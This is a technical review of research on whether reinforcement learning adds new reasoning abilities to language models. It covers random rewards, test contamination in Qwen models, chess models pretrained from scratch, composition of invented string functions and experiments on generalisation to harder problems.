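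where the sum runs over all possible responses z. An exponent α above 1 makes likely responses likelier and unlikely ones rarer. Suppose a model has only two responses to a problem, a correct one with probability 0.6 and a wrong one with probability 0.4. With α = 4, the weights are 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.130 and 0.4⁴ ≈ 0.026, so the correct response now has a probability of about 84%. If the correct response had been the one at 0.4, its probability would have fallen to 16%. No reward is involved, so the method depends on the model giving higher probability to correct responses than to wrong ones.

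Sampling from the power distribution differs from sampling at a low temperature, which sharpens each token choice separately. Suppose one opening has probability 0.4 and leads to a single response, while another has probability 0.6 and leads to three responses of probability 0.2 each. With α = 2, low-temperature sampling squares the probabilities of the openings, which gives 0.16 and 0.36 and favours the second. The power distribution squares the probabilities of the complete responses and then adds them for each opening, which gives 0.16 and 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 and favours the first. Karan and Du argue that this helps in reasoning, where a probable early step may lead only to poor continuations.

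Nobody can compute the sum over all responses, so Karan and Du approximate it. Their sampler writes a block of text, picks a random point, rewrites everything after it, and keeps or rejects the new version based on the probabilities the model assigns to the old and new versions. It repeats this many times before moving to the next block. On MATH-500, the method came close to GRPO, and on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, it could do better than a GRPO model trained on mathematics. Its answers also stayed more varied, which gave it higher pass@k than GRPO.

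*Power-SMC* (2026), a faster sampler for the same distribution, matched or beat the original in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test, at 7 to 40 times the speed. The benefit mostly disappears on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied Karan and Du's method to Qwen3-4B-Base with α = 4. It scored 13.75% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 13.33% for always taking the most likely next token, and 10.0% on 90 problems from the three previous years, compared with 11.1%. The share of responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetitive text is often very probable, so favouring likely text can make repetition more common.

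### Very small or random changes to the weights

If a model already has a skill, a small change to its parameters may be enough to bring it out. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen2.5 model with about 8 billion parameters to 91% on GSM8K by adjusting only 13 numbers. These take up 26 bytes, far too little space for a course in arithmetic. On harder tests, including AIME, the researchers kept 90% of the improvement while training a thousand times fewer parameters than usual. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well.

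The 13-parameter result is for an easy test on which Qwen2.5 models already do well, so they had limited room to improve. A small update can also encode a valuable discovery, but the pretrained network must supply nearly all the knowledge needed to use it.

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made up to 5,000 copies of a model, added small random numbers to the weights of each, scored the copies on a small set of training problems, and had the best 50 vote on each test answer. With equal training compute, this alternative to training mostly matched or beat PPO and GRPO on models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. It still needed correct answers to select the copies, but specifying which 50 of 5,000 to keep takes only about 400 bits of information.

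The method failed on networks that had not been pretrained and on GPT-2, a very small language model. On Countdown, the number game from the earlier experiments on reasoning habits, it began to work well at about 1.5 billion parameters. Gan and Isola conclude that many different small changes to a large pretrained model's weights would each make it better at particular tasks. They suggest that this also partly explains the gains from random rewards, since on some tasks most random changes to the weights improved accuracy.

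However, voting accounts for much of the success. A single altered copy did much worse than 50, and conventional training also improved with 50 votes. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, Gan and Isola found that 19.0 points of the gain came from correcting the format of answers that were already right, and 12.3 points came from problems that the original model had got wrong.

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, obtained similar gains without changing the weights. They added a random bias to the model's output scores, again with selection and voting, and matched or beat the weight changes on most reasoning tasks. Varied outputs from one model and a good way to choose among them therefore seem to be enough, and a hidden specialist near the original weights may not be needed.

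### Test problems that Qwen had already seen

The main objection to many of these experiments is that they evaluated Qwen2.5 models on public tests that included problems the models had already seen. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem and counted how often they completed the rest word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
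|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama, although the missing text was often needed to solve them. Random rewards had helped most on tests that Qwen could complete from memory. Wu and colleagues argue that random rewards make Qwen retrieve memorised answers. This fits the clipping explanation, because the tokens of a memorised solution already have high probabilities.

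To remove memory from the comparison, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps, using fractions, squares and cubes. Exact answers were rare, so they gave partial credit. For a model's answer a and the true answer b, the reward was

r = 1 − ½ min(|a − b|, 1) − ½ min(|a − b| / |b|, 1),

with a tiny constant added to the last denominator to avoid dividing by zero. An answer that is off by 0.5 when the true value is 8,586 earns about 0.75.

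On these problems, correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B until it outperformed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and produced at most small gains on the 5-step problems, and these faded on the 10-step ones. Inverting the reward made performance collapse. The experiment shows that random rewards cannot generally replace real ones, but long decimal arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in more than its novelty. The model may also have fewer useful habits to apply to it.

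Low starting scores also exaggerated some of the gains. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, a standard wrapper around each question, sharply lowered Qwen base models' scores, and that much of the apparent improvement on MATH-500 only brought the model back to its score without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several such papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results and found discrepancies. They argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat prompting with a few worked examples, which requires no training. In the 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues warn that large gains from random rewards on Qwen may not reflect real improvements in capability.

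### Random rewards on new problems

However, memorised answers cannot be the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found gains from random rewards on automatically generated arithmetic problems. They used OLMo-2, whose developers released checkpoints from throughout training. Early checkpoints barely improved even with correct rewards. Later ones improved with correct rewards but hardly at all with random ones. Random rewards produced large gains only in checkpoints from mid-training, a late phase of pretraining on selected, higher-quality data.

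Mao and colleagues' best control compares two checkpoints, one from the end of ordinary pretraining and one from just after the start of mid-training. They trained both on the same saved rollouts with the same random rewards, 16 times each. When trained on the later checkpoint's rollouts, the earlier checkpoint gained an average of 2.9 points and the later one 13.7. With the earlier checkpoint's rollouts, the average gains were 0.6 and 4.5 points. Each comparison used identical rollouts and rewards, so the difference in gains must come from what the models had learned beforehand.

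The fact that two models respond differently to the same set of rollouts also counts against a rival explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2026) proposes that random rewards do less damage to strong models because they produce fewer wrong responses that could be rewarded by accident. This may explain why some sets of rollouts work better than others, but it doesn't explain the difference between models trained on the same set.

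Mao and colleagues report much larger gains for individual runs, including one from 13.5% to 80.0%. These are the best of 16 runs, and picking the best run requires knowing the correct answers, so the averages are a better measure of what random rewards do. Mid-training data may also have included similar arithmetic exercises, in which case the model could have known the type of problem without having seen the exact questions.

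A second experiment replaced the training questions with random tokens. A later checkpoint's accuracy rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in its best run when the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a maths problem and show its reasoning. When the whole prompt was random, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction contains no mathematics, but it can bring out a way of working that training then happens to reinforce.

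*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in reward signals, treats the dispute over clipping, contamination and model strength as unresolved, because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. The explanations are also partly compatible, since clipping can amplify a habit, a memorised answer or a better format, depending on what the model was already likely to write.

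### Small models and short runs

Most of these experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters and trained them for a few hundred to a couple of thousand steps. R1-Zero was far larger and was trained for much longer. None of these studies includes the obvious control, a run of that length with random rewards. Shao and colleagues conclude that training brings out skills already present, but they limit this conclusion to the amount of compute typical of open-source projects.

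The gains from little or no real reward appear to be limited. Shao and colleagues found that models which had already been through reinforcement learning improved very little with almost any reward. In *Neural Thickets*, the benefit of random guessing levelled off as the number of guesses and the size of the model grew, and Gan and Isola leave open whether random guessing can produce very different skills. After DeepSeek's long training run with correct rewards, Qwen2-Math-7B scored 13.5 points higher on the 2025 AIME than Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. That is three times the largest gain that Shao and colleagues got from weak or false rewards on the same contest. The comparison is rough because the two teams started from different models, but it suggests that long training with correct rewards has an effect that random rewards do not.

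In *Spurious Rewards*, random rewards helped larger models more, and in *Neural Thickets*, helpful random changes to the weights became more common as model size increased. A very large base model may therefore have more untapped skill than any of the models tested here.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that the ability to reason without writing out the steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining. At least some reasoning ability therefore seems to grow with the base model. But a model that can do more steps without writing them out may still need reinforcement learning to use a long chain of thought well.

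## Can reinforcement learning build a skill that was not there before?

Experiments on ordinary base models cannot fully show whether reinforcement learning builds new skills, because outsiders don't know what data those models were pretrained on. If a Qwen model fails a problem in 256 attempts but solves it after reinforcement learning, it may have learned a new skill or become better at using something it had already learned from a web page. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, argue that this uncertainty causes much of the disagreement over whether reinforcement learning only improves the use of existing skills.

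Researchers can avoid the problem by pretraining a model on data they control, which has so far limited them to small models. They can also invent a task that no web page describes and train an ordinary model on it. That rules out memorised answers, but the model still has general skills from pretraining, such as reading program code.

### Chess models trained from scratch

Chess suits controlled pretraining because records of human games are plentiful and a program can check every move. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, put chess models of up to 1 billion parameters, the smallest with 5 million, through the same stages as a reasoning model:

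1. Pretraining on games that people played on the website Lichess, from a collection of 54 billion tokens. The models saw moves and no words.
2. Supervised fine-tuning on 33,000 puzzles with examples of reasoning. Each example lists possible continuations of the game, which another pretrained model had proposed, and ends with the best of them.
3. GRPO on 62,300 puzzles, with eight rollouts for each. A rollout earned a reward of 1 only if it gave every move of the solution.

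The researchers deleted every game that contained a position from any puzzle and kept the test puzzles separate from the training puzzles, so the models could not solve a test puzzle from memory.

To see what reinforcement learning changed, Shen and colleagues took a 50-million-parameter model and calculated its probability of playing each legal move in the test positions, averaged over 128 sampled chains of thought. On easy puzzles, the correct move was usually already among the model's three most likely moves, and training raised its probability further. Two other changes were more common on hard puzzles. Training lifted some correct moves from a probability below 5% into the top three, which the researchers call tail discovery. It also raised the probability of some wrong moves that were already in the top three, while the correct move stayed outside it.

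In one of the hardest puzzles, the pretrained model assigned about 95% probability to a wrong move and almost none to the correct one. Fine-tuning spread the probability over many moves, and reinforcement learning then made the correct move the most likely, although one wrong move remained quite likely. Fine-tuning had therefore contributed to the improvement by making the original wrong move less likely.

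A 5% threshold is generous in what it counts as discovery. A model that gives a move a 4% chance has about a 28% chance of playing it at least once in eight rollouts, so ordinary sampling could have found many of these moves. Complete solutions are rarer, because a model solving a puzzle that needs three such moves gets all of them right about once in 15,600 attempts (0.04³).

Shen and colleagues also tested whether training had only sharpened the fine-tuned model, as Karan and Du's sampler does, by raising every probability to the same power. The best single exponent after 750 steps was 1.35, but it accounted for only 17% of the difference between the two policies. Even fitting a separate exponent for each position accounted for only about half in the typical case. Reinforcement learning therefore did more than make the model's likely outputs more likely.

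### Why pass@16 hardly moved

Training kept raising the chess models' pass@1, but for all except the smallest of the four sizes compared, pass@16 stayed nearly flat or fell slightly. Some made-up figures show how this can happen while the model is learning to find moves it used to miss. Suppose each puzzle has a one-move solution and training changes the probability of that move:

| Probability of the correct move | Change in pass@1 (points) | Change in pass@16 (points) |
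|---|---|---|
| 30% → 80% | +50 | +0.3 |
| 3% → 25% | +22 | +60 |
| 3% → 0.5% | −2.5 | −31 |

Improvement on easy puzzles barely raises pass@16. On hard puzzles, two losses like the one in the last row cancel the pass@16 gain in the middle row, while average pass@1 still rises. Chen and colleagues found a similar mix of gains and losses in mathematics.

The choice of training puzzles may also have mattered. About 70% came from the two easiest of five difficulty levels, where coverage had little room to improve. For the larger models, using the same compute for more pretraining often raised pass@16 further than using it for more reinforcement learning.

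Because the models reason in chess moves, Shen and colleagues could read each chain of thought as a search tree. Training widened the search to more candidate moves but hardly deepened it. The models proposed better moves, mentioned the correct one more often and got better at choosing the best candidate they had considered. They still struggled to find lines longer than five moves. The researchers measured results by depth only up to four half-moves (a half-move is one player's turn), and even at that depth the 50-million-parameter model seldom found the whole line after 1,000 steps.

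The all-or-nothing reward may be part of the reason. A model that gets each move right half the time completes a six-move solution in only 1.6% of its attempts, and an attempt with five correct moves followed by a mistake gets no reward.

### A scaling law for pretraining and reinforcement learning

By starting reinforcement learning from many different pretrained models, 36 combinations in all, Shen and colleagues could measure how the result depends on pretraining. They summarise it in one formula:

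R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref).

R is the model's pass@1 on puzzles of intermediate difficulty, and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, counted in arithmetic operations. C_ref is a fixed reference amount of 10²⁰ operations. When C equals C_ref, the second term is zero and R equals f(L).

L is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the pretrained model predicts the next token in human games it has not seen. Lower is better. The function f has the form

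f(L) = a + b · exp(−cL),

with fitted values of about 0.031 for a, 130 for b and 12.85 for c. A model with a loss of 0.55 would reach about 14% accuracy at the reference compute, and one with a loss of 0.50 about 24%. A small improvement in predicting human moves thus goes with a large improvement after reinforcement learning.

The factor g is the accuracy gained from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. It depends on N, the number of parameters, and T, the number of pretraining tokens:

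g(N, T) = a′ + b′ · log₁₀ T + c′ · log₁₀ N.

Pretraining tokens have the larger coefficient. When the researchers refitted the law with one model size left out at a time, a tenfold increase in tokens raised g by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points. More pretraining therefore gives reinforcement learning a better starting point and makes it work faster.

Pretraining loss and final performance were very closely linked, with a rank correlation of 0.93 in absolute value at 10¹⁶ operations of reinforcement learning and 0.99 at 10²⁰. By the end, the models ranked in almost exactly the same order as they had after pretraining. The law predicted the accuracy of held-out runs with a typical error of about 2 percentage points. The error rose to nearly 5 points when the researchers used the smaller models to predict the accuracy of the largest ones in this comparison, which had 680 million parameters.

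The formula is a local approximation, since accuracy cannot keep rising by a fixed amount for every tenfold increase in compute. Only the 20-million-parameter models trained long enough for the researchers to estimate where their accuracy would level off. The estimated ceilings ranged from 12% to 47% and were higher for models with lower pretraining loss, so unlimited reinforcement learning would not have made up for weak pretraining. Even so, the best share of compute to give reinforcement learning grew with the total budget, from about 20% at 50 million parameters to 28% at 680 million.

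Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in text. They pretrained a model with about 1 billion parameters, mostly on mathematical web pages, and started the later training stages from 14 checkpoints taken between 10 and 200 billion tokens of pretraining. Checkpoints with more pretraining improved faster and reached higher final performance. The coefficients probably apply only to chess, where the vocabulary has 81 tokens and each puzzle has one accepted solution.

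### Composing invented functions

The scaling law shows how much reinforcement learning depends on pretraining, but not what reinforcement learning can add. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether it can add the ability to combine skills the model already has. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of characters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16.

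Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned the functions one at a time. It was given each function's definition and worked out some outputs. It was then fine-tuned on its correct reasoning with the definitions removed, so it had to remember what each function's name meant.

Suppose func_15 doubles the first letter of a string and func_16 reverses the string. To work out func_16(func_15(cab)), the model must start from the inside. Doubling the first letter gives "ccab", and reversing that gives "bacc". If it applies the functions in the wrong order, it gets "bbac". This is a Level 2 problem because it nests two functions. Adding a third function that deletes vowels would make it a Level 3 problem with the answer "bcc".

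In the second stage, Yuan and colleagues trained the model with reinforcement learning. It saw only the functions' names and received a reward of 1 for producing the correct final string. They trained it on one set of functions and tested it on the rest, which it knew individually but had not practised in this stage.

| Second stage | Level 2 accuracy (%) | Level 3 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25 | near 0 |
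| Imitation of its own correct Level 2 solutions | 15 | at most 2.6 |
| Reinforcement learning on Level 2 problems | 64 | 27 |

Reinforcement learning on Level 2 problems also raised accuracy at Level 4 from 1% to about 15%, although the model had never practised nesting more than two functions. Nesting functions is a separate skill from applying them one at a time. After reinforcement learning on single functions, the model applied them correctly about 90% of the time. If it could nest them perfectly, it would have scored about 81% at Level 2, but it scored less than 25%.

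Like STaR, the imitation method repeatedly fine-tunes the model on its own successful attempts, here at the same Level 2 problems. Unlike with GRPO, the model learns nothing from its failures. This may be why imitation did so much worse, but the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports a similar contrast in a model pretrained entirely on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, so its whole pretraining distribution was known. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more attempts, while imitation of successful attempts helped early and then stalled.

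It is less certain that nesting was new to Llama. Its training data surely included program code with nested function calls, and fine-tuning on single functions may have suppressed an ability that reinforcement learning then restored. But if so, training the model to imitate correct nested solutions should have restored it too, and that barely helped. The skill also carried over to the number game Countdown. A model that had learned the game's single steps, but had been trained to combine steps only on strings, solved 35% of Level 3 Countdown problems.

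Training a model on separate skills is usually a poor way to teach it to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that after reinforcement learning, models often exceeded 69% accuracy on individual mathematical skills but in almost all cases failed on problems that needed two of them together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks also improves the single skills, but practice on single skills does not teach the combination.

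Practice on short combinations can also help with longer ones in real mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins pairs of problems so that the answer to one supplies a number for the next. After training on these pairs, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 69% of chains of three problems, compared with 40% after training on the separate problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78% and 58%. Both models could already solve many such chains, so this is evidence of more reliable composition, not of a new skill.

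The structure of a combination matters as well as its length. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, tracked the expressions that models wrote in Countdown. During training, the models mastered balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deep, lopsided ones. They stayed unreliable on expressions with most of the operations on the right-hand side, such as a − (b × (c + d)). However, they learned to use some structures that had not appeared in training.

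### Long plateaus and sudden success

Yuan and colleagues' model could already solve some of its training problems, whereas Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, began with problems their model always failed. They turned Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about building factories that sort robots, into a small new programming language. Each robot carries a strip of coloured tape. A program can remove the front colour and branch on it, or add a colour to the end, and it must accept or reject the robot.

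In one family of problems, called HAS, the program must accept a tape if the tape contains a given run of colours, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The program has to keep track of how much of the run it has matched so far. For example, if it has matched two greens and then reads a third, it should still count two greens as matched, because the last two may begin the right run.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test problems in this family within 128 attempts each. That is 12,800 failures, which puts its average success rate below about 1 in 4,000. Sun and colleagues then tried three rewards on 742 training problems:

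- With a reward only for programs that passed every test, the model learned nothing, because no rollout earned it.
- With a reward equal to the share of tests passed, the model improved for about 100 steps and then stalled. Fewer than 0.01% of its programs passed every test.
- With partial credit first and the strict reward afterwards, fewer than 1% of its programs passed for about 450 steps. Then the success rate suddenly climbed to nearly 100%.

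Combining partial credit with the strict reward worked where neither did alone. Partial credit shows which failed programs are closer to working, but it can also reward a dead end. For example, a program that rejects every robot passes every test in which rejection is correct. The strict reward removes the incentive to settle for such programs, but it helps only once the model produces some complete solutions.

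Sun and colleagues call the jump "grokking", meaning sudden improvement after a long period without visible progress. The underlying improvement could be gradual rather than a sudden insight. Each training step had 768 rollouts, so a success rate of 0.01% would produce a complete solution about once in 13 steps. Each success makes further successes more likely, but a fiftyfold increase from 0.01% to 0.5% still looks flat on a graph.

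Practice on easier families could replace partial credit, but only if they were similar in structure to HAS. After some basic problems, the researchers gave the model one of two intermediate families of about equal difficulty. The model mastered HAS almost completely after practising matching repeated colour patterns, but not after practising reading the tape as a binary number and comparing it with a threshold. Storing successful programs and reusing them in later steps made the jump happen earlier, but the model then took longer to reach full accuracy.

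The method failed on PREPEND, a harder Manufactoria family. Partial credit rose a little and then levelled off, and no program ever passed all its tests. In another set of tasks, the model had to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. It could already solve a few of these, so the strict reward was enough, and the success rate jumped to about 70% near step 200.

The HAS result is the clearest case of discovery among these experiments, because the task was new, the initial success rate was extremely low, and the model eventually solved almost every problem. The model received more guidance than R1-Zero did, because failed attempts could earn partial credit. But nobody showed it a solution, so the method still counts as self-exploration.

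### How much prior exposure a skill needs

Zhang and colleagues controlled all of their models' training data. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of generated word problems, each a chain of arithmetic operations in a simple setting such as a zoo or a school. They counted an attempt as correct only if every step and the final answer were right, which rules out lucky guesses.

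In their first experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. The base model could sometimes solve problems with 11 to 14 operations within 128 attempts, but almost never those with 15 to 20. The researchers then ran GRPO on 200,000 samples from one of four difficulty ranges.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, training raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whatever the difficulty of the training problems. On longer problems, training at 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42 points, including on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the model had not trained on. Training on much easier or much harder problems didn't have this effect. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend training at the "edge of competence", on problems that a model fails with one attempt but solves with many. They suggest updating the selection as the model improves.

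This may explain much of the dispute over pass@k, because ordinary mathematics tests mostly contain the kinds of problem that pretraining already covers.

Another experiment varied how often a setting appeared in pretraining. All the models learned to solve problems with up to 20 operations in one setting. For a second setting, pretraining included only problems with two operations, and the share of these problems differed between models. The researchers then trained every model with GRPO on equal parts of both settings, using problems of all lengths.

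When the second setting made up none of the pretraining data, or only 0.1%, reinforcement learning failed to carry the skill over. With 1%, the model learned to solve even problems with 20 operations in the second setting, and pass@128 rose by as much as 60 points. The model needed to have seen only short problems in that setting, but enough of them to learn how it expresses basic relationships. Reinforcement learning could then connect these to the longer reasoning the model knew from the other setting.

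The 1% threshold should not be applied to large models. If the percentage refers to tokens, 1% of this pretraining set is 100 million tokens, which is a lot of training data for such a small model. The same share of the 14.8 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used would be 148 billion. A large model might need a far smaller share, because the number of examples may matter rather than their proportion.

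Developers can also supply the missing exposure after pretraining. Before starting reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues added mid-training on problems near the edge of the model's ability. For the same total compute, the combination beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems.

### When discovery has been observed

Reinforcement learning has made very rare solutions common when the model already knew the component skills and some early attempts earned a reward. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model learned to solve chains of three to five algebra problems through reinforcement learning only if its fine-tuning had included chains of two. Without those examples it made no progress, although it could solve each part. The paper describes this result as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result on composition, but the need for an early reward can explain the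 apparent conflict. Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs of functions, which their model sometimes got right from the start, whereas a model that has never chained anything would seldom get three to five parts right by chance.

*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) supports this explanation with another set of string functions. Applying reinforcement learning directly to chains of four functions left accuracy below 3%. Fine-tuning on composed examples first raised accuracy to 40–48%, depending on the functions. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 50–61% with half as many training tokens as the direct attempt.

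The first rewards can therefore come from short combinations, partial credit, a structurally similar task or a few examples. The training problems must also require the new combination, and the model must not already solve them within a modest number of attempts. These conditions have not always been enough, since partial credit failed on PREPEND. What the model learns can also be fragile, as *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, 2026) found with an inverse version of the string task.

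Almost all the discoveries in these experiments are new combinations of skills the models already had. When Sun and colleagues tested their trained model on problems that combined bouncing-ball skills it had practised separately, it solved 60–70% of them, up from almost none. Its success rate stayed near zero on problems that needed a different idea, such as recognising that special starting conditions make the motion repeat exactly. *OMEGA* reports the same failure in mathematics. But these models had at most a few billion parameters and trained on narrow sets of problems, so the limit may be different for a large model with many more skills to combine.

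## Does the trained reasoning survive harder or altered versions of the same task?

The easiest way to check whether a trained skill holds up is to test the model on new problems of the same kind. DeepSeek reports that R1 solved 75% of the 2025 AIME and 79.8% of the 2024 contest. The 2025 contest took place after R1's release, so a model that could only recall old answers would have scored close to zero on it.

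One 2025 AIME problem, which Pang and Wang discuss, asks for the sum of all number bases b > 9 in which the numeral 17 divides the numeral 97. In base b, 17 means b + 7 and 97 means 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 must divide 56. It must also be greater than 16, because b > 9, so it is 28 or 56. That makes b either 21 or 49, and the answer is 70. Nobody could have looked up this problem in 2024, but the method is a standard part of preparing for the contest. The 2025 contest also had the same syllabus, length and answer format as earlier ones, so it is a mild shift from the problems R1 practised on.

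Even this mild shift may have exposed some memorisation. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, note that human contestants did better in 2025 than in 2024, while the models they tested did worse. One explanation is that those models had seen some of the 2024 problems in training. R1's five-point drop is only one or two problems, too few to draw a conclusion from.

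### A strategy that disappears on harder tasks

Pang and Wang built a task in which they could control the size of the shift and see how the model reasoned. Yuan and colleagues had trained a model, with some success, to work out the output of nested string functions. Pang and Wang reversed this task by giving their model a function's code and an output, and having it find several different inputs that produce that output.

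In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained for 200 steps of GRPO on 18 functions. Each problem gave an output of four to six digits, and the model had to find two inputs. After training, it reached about 90% accuracy on six functions it had not practised, as long as the output lengths and the number of inputs to find stayed the same.

The harder tests include a function that shortens its input by one digit. It replaces the first digit with the remainder when the sum of the first and last digits is divided by 5. It then replaces each middle digit with its own remainder after division by 5, and drops the last digit. Suppose the model has to find three inputs that produce 424331344. Each input must have ten digits. The middle eight can be 24331344, because digits below 5 don't change, and the first and last must add up to 4, 9 or 14. So 4243313440, 3243313441 and 2243313442 all work.

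Pang and Wang call this derivation, because the structure of the function determines most of the digits. The alternative is enumeration, in which the model guesses a complete string, checks it and guesses again. Only one in 5⁹ (about two million) ten-digit strings gives the output above, so enumeration has almost no chance of succeeding.

On familiar problems, the trained model used derivation in 85% of its responses. Asking for three to six inputs instead of two did little harm, and accuracy stayed above 80%. The model used derivation in less than half of its responses on three harder tests, which had longer outputs, longer outputs with more answers, and functions that change the length of the string. Accuracy on the length-changing functions was 6%. Most of the failures were loops in which the model kept guessing until it ran out of tokens.

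Lack of ability doesn't explain this well, since the model had reliably derived answers on functions it had never practised, and the example above needs hardly any arithmetic. However, the length-changing test alters other things too, as the example has a longer output than any in training and asks for an extra input. The change of strategy also can't explain all of the lost accuracy, because the model still used derivation in 48% of its responses on this test but got far fewer than 48% right.

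The model seems to settle on a strategy early. Pang and Wang trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity before it wrote any reasoning. The classifier predicted the strategy better than a chance baseline that accounted for which function the problem used. They suggest that the model starts some problems with a ready-made approach instead of choosing one after studying the function.

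### Why one-answer tasks helped

Pang and Wang then trained a second model on an equal mixture of the original problems and problems with exactly one valid input. One of the added functions reverses the string and adds 1 to every digit, with 9 becoming 0. For the output 3052, undoing the addition gives 2941, and reversing that gives 1492, the only correct input.

With these problems added, the share of derivation on the length-changing functions rose from 48% to 92%, and accuracy rose from 6% to 25%. Over three pairs of training runs, average accuracy was 5.3% without the added problems and 21.7% with them. The added problems were not clearly harder than the original ones, and they resemble the harder tests less, because the tests all ask for several inputs. Adding more functions with several valid inputs did not produce these gains, so greater variety is not the reason for them.

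Pang and Wang explain the result by treating reasoning as a search that narrows down a set of candidates. If M of N possible inputs are correct, finding a correct one takes log₂(N/M) bits of information, or about 21 bits for the ten-digit example. A wrong guess eliminates one string out of ten billion, while noticing that the function treats each middle digit separately settles eight digits at once.

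Let p(s) be the probability that the model will go on to succeed from a partly written response s. Pang and Wang show that the credit due to the next token is the change it makes to that probability,

Δp = p(after the token) − p(before the token).

If an equation for the first and last digits raises the chance of success from 20% to 70%, the tokens that complete the equation share a credit of 0.5, while another wrong guess receives roughly zero.

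GRPO can't measure Δp for single tokens, but Pang and Wang prove that for large groups its expected update approximately equals an update that weights each token by Δp, divided by √(p₀(1 − p₀)), where p₀ is the model's success rate on the problem. A reward for the final answer alone can therefore favour steps that eliminate many candidates. Derivation has a clearer advantage when only one input is correct, because guessing then almost never earns a reward, whereas it sometimes does when several inputs are correct.

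The proof covers only the problems a model trains on, so it doesn't establish which strategy the model will use elsewhere. The first model had also learned derivation from this kind of reward, but abandoned it on harder tests. Two more experiments support the explanation. In one, Pang and Wang cut the token allowance from about 8,000 to 5,000, and in the other they banned certain digits from the inputs. Both changes make guessing less effective, and derivation became more common in each case.

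When trained on three one-answer problems for every ordinary one, the model used derivation more often than with an equal mixture but was less accurate. On one problem it worked out the first few digits, wrote that it would solve for the rest "similarly", and then gave two wrong answers. It had less training in producing several complete solutions, so it carried out a good method badly.

Pang and Wang picked the base model to make the effect visible. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached only 27% on the familiar problems after training, while Qwen3-4B-Instruct was already at 98% after 20 steps. Their main results therefore come from one model for which the task was just within reach, and a stronger model might keep its strategy for longer.

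### Harder, combined and unfamiliar mathematics

*OMEGA* applies a similar idea to mathematics, with 40 generators that each produce variants of one kind of problem at increasing levels of difficulty. Each experiment trains Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 problems. The paper then tests three kinds of generalisation, whose names are adapted from the philosopher Margaret Boden's work on creativity.

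Exploratory generalisation means using a known method on a bigger problem. For example, a model practises counting the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of a regular octagon, then has to do the same for a twelve-sided figure. The model trained on the two easiest difficulty levels and was tested on the third. On logic-grid puzzles, which it solved 30% of the time before training, accuracy rose by 61 percentage points at the practised levels and by 53 at the harder one. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points.

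Training helped less as the problems got harder. On the task of finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, training on the two easiest levels raised accuracy at level 3 from 6% to 10%. Accuracy at level 5 stayed at 3%, even after training on levels 1 to 4.

Compositional generalisation means combining methods that the model practised separately. In one experiment, the model trained on finding greatest common divisors of whole numbers and roots of polynomials. The test was to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, such as x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. These factor into (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1. Training did not improve accuracy on this test. Accuracy rose by 15 points for the most successful pair of skills, but swapping either skill for a related one made the gain much smaller.

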